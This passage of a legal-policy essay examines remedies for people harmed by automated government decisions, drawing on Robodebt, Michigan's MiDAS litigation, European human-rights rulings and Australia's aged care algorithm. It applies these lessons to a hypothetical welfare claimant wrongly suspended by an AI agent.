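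Independent oversight had failed earlier, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law. The agency then resumed it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, officials had misled the Ombudsman about legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security legislation.

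In May 2020, during a class action, the government promised to refund 470,000 debts. The case settled that November. Besides the refunds and cancelled debts, the settlement provided A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 for each of roughly 400,000 people before legal costs. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called the scheme a "shameful chapter". At the time, he saw no proof that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

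Damages for misfeasance in public office require proof that an official knew she was acting unlawfully or did not care. The Royal Commission found that proof, or much of it, and the claimants' lawyers went back to court to seek those damages. In September 2025 the government agreed, subject to the court's approval, to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation.

The group case achieved what individual appeals could not, because a government can avoid a ruling by cancelling one person's debt but gains little from this when hundreds of thousands are suing. The inquiry could compel officials to testify and hand over documents that no single claimant would have known to request.

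Both would work less well against an agent. Every Robodebt claimant could point to the same flawed calculation, but an agent might wrongly suspend 10,000 people for many different reasons. Differences between claimants ruled out a group case in *Cahoo*. Claimants would do better to challenge what the agent's cases have in common, such as the absence of any warning or of a legal basis. And if the larger Australian settlement depended on what officials knew, victims of an agent could be limited to the smaller kind, since there may be no memo showing that any official knew of the problem.

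### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging or the Department of Social Services' advice that the plan was unlawful. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head should have stayed out of that decision because of a close association with one of the six. The investigation began in April 2025.

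The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because it had obtained the key admissions under its compulsory powers, and a criminal court could not admit them as evidence. In separate disciplinary proceedings, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. Some were fined or demoted, but none lost their job as a result.

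A decade of scrutiny produced two findings of corruption and no prosecutions, even though people had written the rule, received legal warnings and hidden them. The same institutions are unlikely to achieve more after an agent's mistake. Refunds mattered more to most of the victims, and did not depend on identifying a guilty official.

### Suing officials and suing the state

Identifying an individual matters much more in American law. The main federal civil rights statute, Section 1983, lets people sue any "person" who violates their constitutional rights under state authority. In *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state is not a person. Federal courts can order state officials to obey the Constitution in future, but in *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), a case about late welfare payments in Illinois, the Supreme Court barred those courts from ordering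 a state to pay benefits it had wrongly withheld.

That leaves the officials, but they have qualified immunity, which defeated the claims against the MiDAS officials in 2023. The rule is meant to let people do public jobs without fear of ruinous lawsuits over unsettled law.

Individual liability works poorly for automated harm, even without immunity. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), an official is liable only for her own misconduct, not for that of her staff. In Ms A's case, different officials set up the agent and read its weekly totals, and none of them had heard of her. As an office hands more work to an agent, each official does less herself and has a stronger defence.

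Officials rarely pay damages themselves. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid 99.98% of the money claimants recovered in civil rights cases against the police in 81 jurisdictions. Suing an official is therefore mostly a way of suing the government, and the official's immunity protects the government's budget.

Cities and counties have no such protection. People can sue them under Section 1983 for harm caused by their policies, and in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980) the Supreme Court held that a city cannot use its officials' good faith as a defense. If a city ran Ms A's welfare office, she could argue that the agent's goal and permissions were the city's policy. That reading seems natural, but no court appears to have considered it.

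People whom MiDAS had accused of fraud brought a class action in Michigan's own courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, suing the agency instead of its staff under the due process clause of the state constitution. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that their time limit for suing ran from the day the state took their money, not from the software's finding of fraud. In July 2022 it held, by four votes to three, that they could claim damages from the state. The majority reasoned that courts must be able to enforce constitutional rights, and that damages are available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to the legislature or the legislature has provided an adequate remedy. The dissenting judges thought the legislature should decide when taxpayers pay compensation.

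The dissent was in line with the US Supreme Court's general approach. Six weeks earlier, in *Egbert v. Boule*, the Court had refused to allow new kinds of damages claims against federal officers without a statute. But the practical case for *Bauserman* is strong where software causes the harm, since the state chose the system, kept the money and is the only defendant that can find everyone affected. Michigan settled for $20 million in October 2022. The ruling binds only Michigan's courts, and a claimant in most other states would still have to find an official to sue.

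### Who pays for the state's own mistakes

The Strasbourg Court does not have this difficulty, because every case before it is against a state. In *Moskal v Poland* (2009), it held that authorities may correct their mistakes, but not at the expense of the individual concerned. A mother had given up her job after the authorities granted her an early-retirement pension to care for her sick child. Ten months later they reassessed the same medical evidence, decided she had never qualified and stopped the pension, which was her only income. The Court found, by four votes to three, that Poland had violated her right to property.

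In *Čakarević v. Croatia*, the European Court of Human Rights applied the principle to money already paid. The office had overpaid the claimant's unemployment benefit for almost three years before it demanded about 2,600 euros back with interest.

Neither woman had to show which official had made the mistake, so it should make no difference if an agent had made it. Under these rulings, an office that used one agent to approve claims and another to recover overpayments could not simply pass the cost of the first agent's mistakes on to claimants who had acted honestly. But both women were poor and had relied on the payments, so a small deduction from someone with a comfortable income would probably be lawful.

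Ms A's case is easier, because the state's mistake took money she was entitled to. *Moskal* also supports her claim for the harm of losing her only income overnight, which a refund months later does not undo.

### A reviewer who has to ask the algorithm again

Refunds and damages address past harm. A person who still needs the benefit needs someone with the power to change the decision, and Australia has removed that power from part of its aged care system.

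Since November 2025, an assessor has visited each older person who applies for help at home and entered answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm converts the answers into a funding level. An official formally makes the decision, but documents released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that she may override the result only to recommend certain short-term services or residential care. She may not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of home support.

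The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to evidence to a Senate inquiry, the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. It had tested the questions in 2023 on 22,002 assessments. The department's consultants, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data mainly for a system that would run alongside existing funding assessments. They said it was outside their remit to judge whether the tool was good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

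In The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt*, the independent MP Kate Chaney writes that an internal reviewer or the Administrative Review Tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. This seems right in effect, although the limit comes from the funding rules rather than the tribunal's powers. The tribunal's statute allows it to set a decision aside and substitute another, but it must apply the same law as the official who made the decision. According to the department's documents, section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires officials to set funding levels in accordance with the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. If the rules make the algorithm's result the funding level, the tribunal cannot lawfully substitute a different one.

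Whether this is an effective remedy depends on what went wrong. If the assessor recorded that a man can shower alone when he can't, a new assessment will correct the answer and probably the result. But if the algorithm gives too little weight to his combination of dementia and poor eyesight, correct answers will produce the same wrong result every time. In *Kingsley v United Kingdom* (2000), a case about gambling licences, the Strasbourg Court said that a reviewing court must be able to take the decision itself or send it to an impartial body for a new one. Sending the case back to the body whose fairness was in doubt was not enough. Like the reviewing court in that case, the reviewer here has found a fault she cannot correct, although the algorithm is not biased in the way the licensing board appeared to be.

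Australia can defend the rule by pointing out that courts cannot change tax rates either. Article 13 does not guarantee a way to challenge legislation, and the ICCPR, which binds Australia, contains no right to a particular level of home care. A fixed method also treats similar cases the same way when money is short. But a taxpayer can look up the rate and check the calculation. The department published information about the funding algorithm only on 6 October 2026, and it is unclear whether outside experts can use it to reproduce people's results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Unless they can, a rule that leaves the reviewer powerless is hard to defend, whatever the treaty says.

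Sending a case back to an AI agent would be stranger still, because the answer might change for no reason. If Ms A's agent wrongly counted her brother's transfers as wages in 80% of runs, three reruns would give her about an even chance of getting at least one correct answer. Another claimant with the same bank statements might get the wrong answer all three times.

### Australia's proposed rules

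The department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's results by mid-2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Many came from people who had asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse, and whom the tool had put on a lower level. Neither this figure nor the Ombudsman's October report, which EconoTimes summarises, measures how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law letting officials substitute a decision when a result is clinically inappropriate.

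The government prefers a narrower remedy. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the minister said that older people could already seek a review and that the new clinical check would apply to "a very small number of assessments". The government expects its review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

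The Senate has gone further, passing a bill from opposition senator Anne Ruston that would let assessors vary the algorithm's result and, the Aged Care Guide reports, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used. The House of Representatives had not passed the bill when iTnews published its report. In late November, a Senate committee's interim report again called for an immediate change in the law (Yesil 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

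All of these proposals concern only aged care. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill covering the whole federal government. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, people would oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them, and anyone affected would have a fast right of review. These protections would help Ms A find out about the agent and stop it, but Chaney does not list compensation among them.

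The bill would carry out two of the Royal Commission's recommendations, which the Attorney-General's Department quotes in full in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). The first is for a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain explanations, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. The second is for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Both are worded only as steps the government "should consider". The government accepted them and is still considering them, and Chaney complains in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* that it has not carried them out.

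The Attorney-General is to develop the government's own framework as one of five priorities for AI safety. That framework matters more than Chaney's bill, because private members' bills seldom become law in Australia. Its disclosure rules would have little existing practice to build on. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions and found that four disclosed doing so, iTnews reports. Publishing algorithms would be a good safeguard against another Robodebt, since any accountant could have spotted the averaging. It would help much less with an AI agent, whose published instructions might be entirely sensible.

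### Who holds the evidence

Ms A's brother can testify that the transfers were gifts, but she needs the office's records for her other claims. To prove that the agent collected after three days instead of 28, she needs the date of the letter, the time of the withdrawal and the setting that was supposed to prevent early collection. To prove that her surname influenced the result, she needs an expert to rerun her file. The expert would need the original records and model, the agent's instructions and any notes from earlier cases.

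The office holds some of this, but a contractor may hold the logs and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model. The office should secure access to these records in its contracts before it switches the agent on. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies that use high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for a benefits dispute. Ms A's agent looked back over 14 months of deposits, and under Robodebt, people were asked for payslips from years before. A fair rule would require an office to keep its logs for as long as it can pursue the debt.

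English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. They convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. In December 2019, in a group action by 555 claimants, a judge found that faults in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. Most defendants could not have found those faults, because the Post Office and its supplier held the data.

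Other courts have moved the burden of proof to whoever holds the information. The Strasbourg Court expects the state to explain events that lie wholly, or in large part, within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, a rule it developed for deaths and injuries in custody. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a Danish employer had to prove its pay system did not discriminate, because the system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. An agent that cannot explain its results closely resembles that pay system. *Danfoss* would be Ms A's best precedent for a claim about her surname if she had figures showing that the agent suspended members of her minority more often. She should not need a precedent to make the office prove the debt itself, since the office claims that she owes the money.

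Shifting the burden of proof to an office that has lost its logs would not decide the case, though a government might object that it would let people who really were hiding wages win. The office could still produce a payslip or a statement from an employer, and if the person did have undeclared work, it could usually find one.
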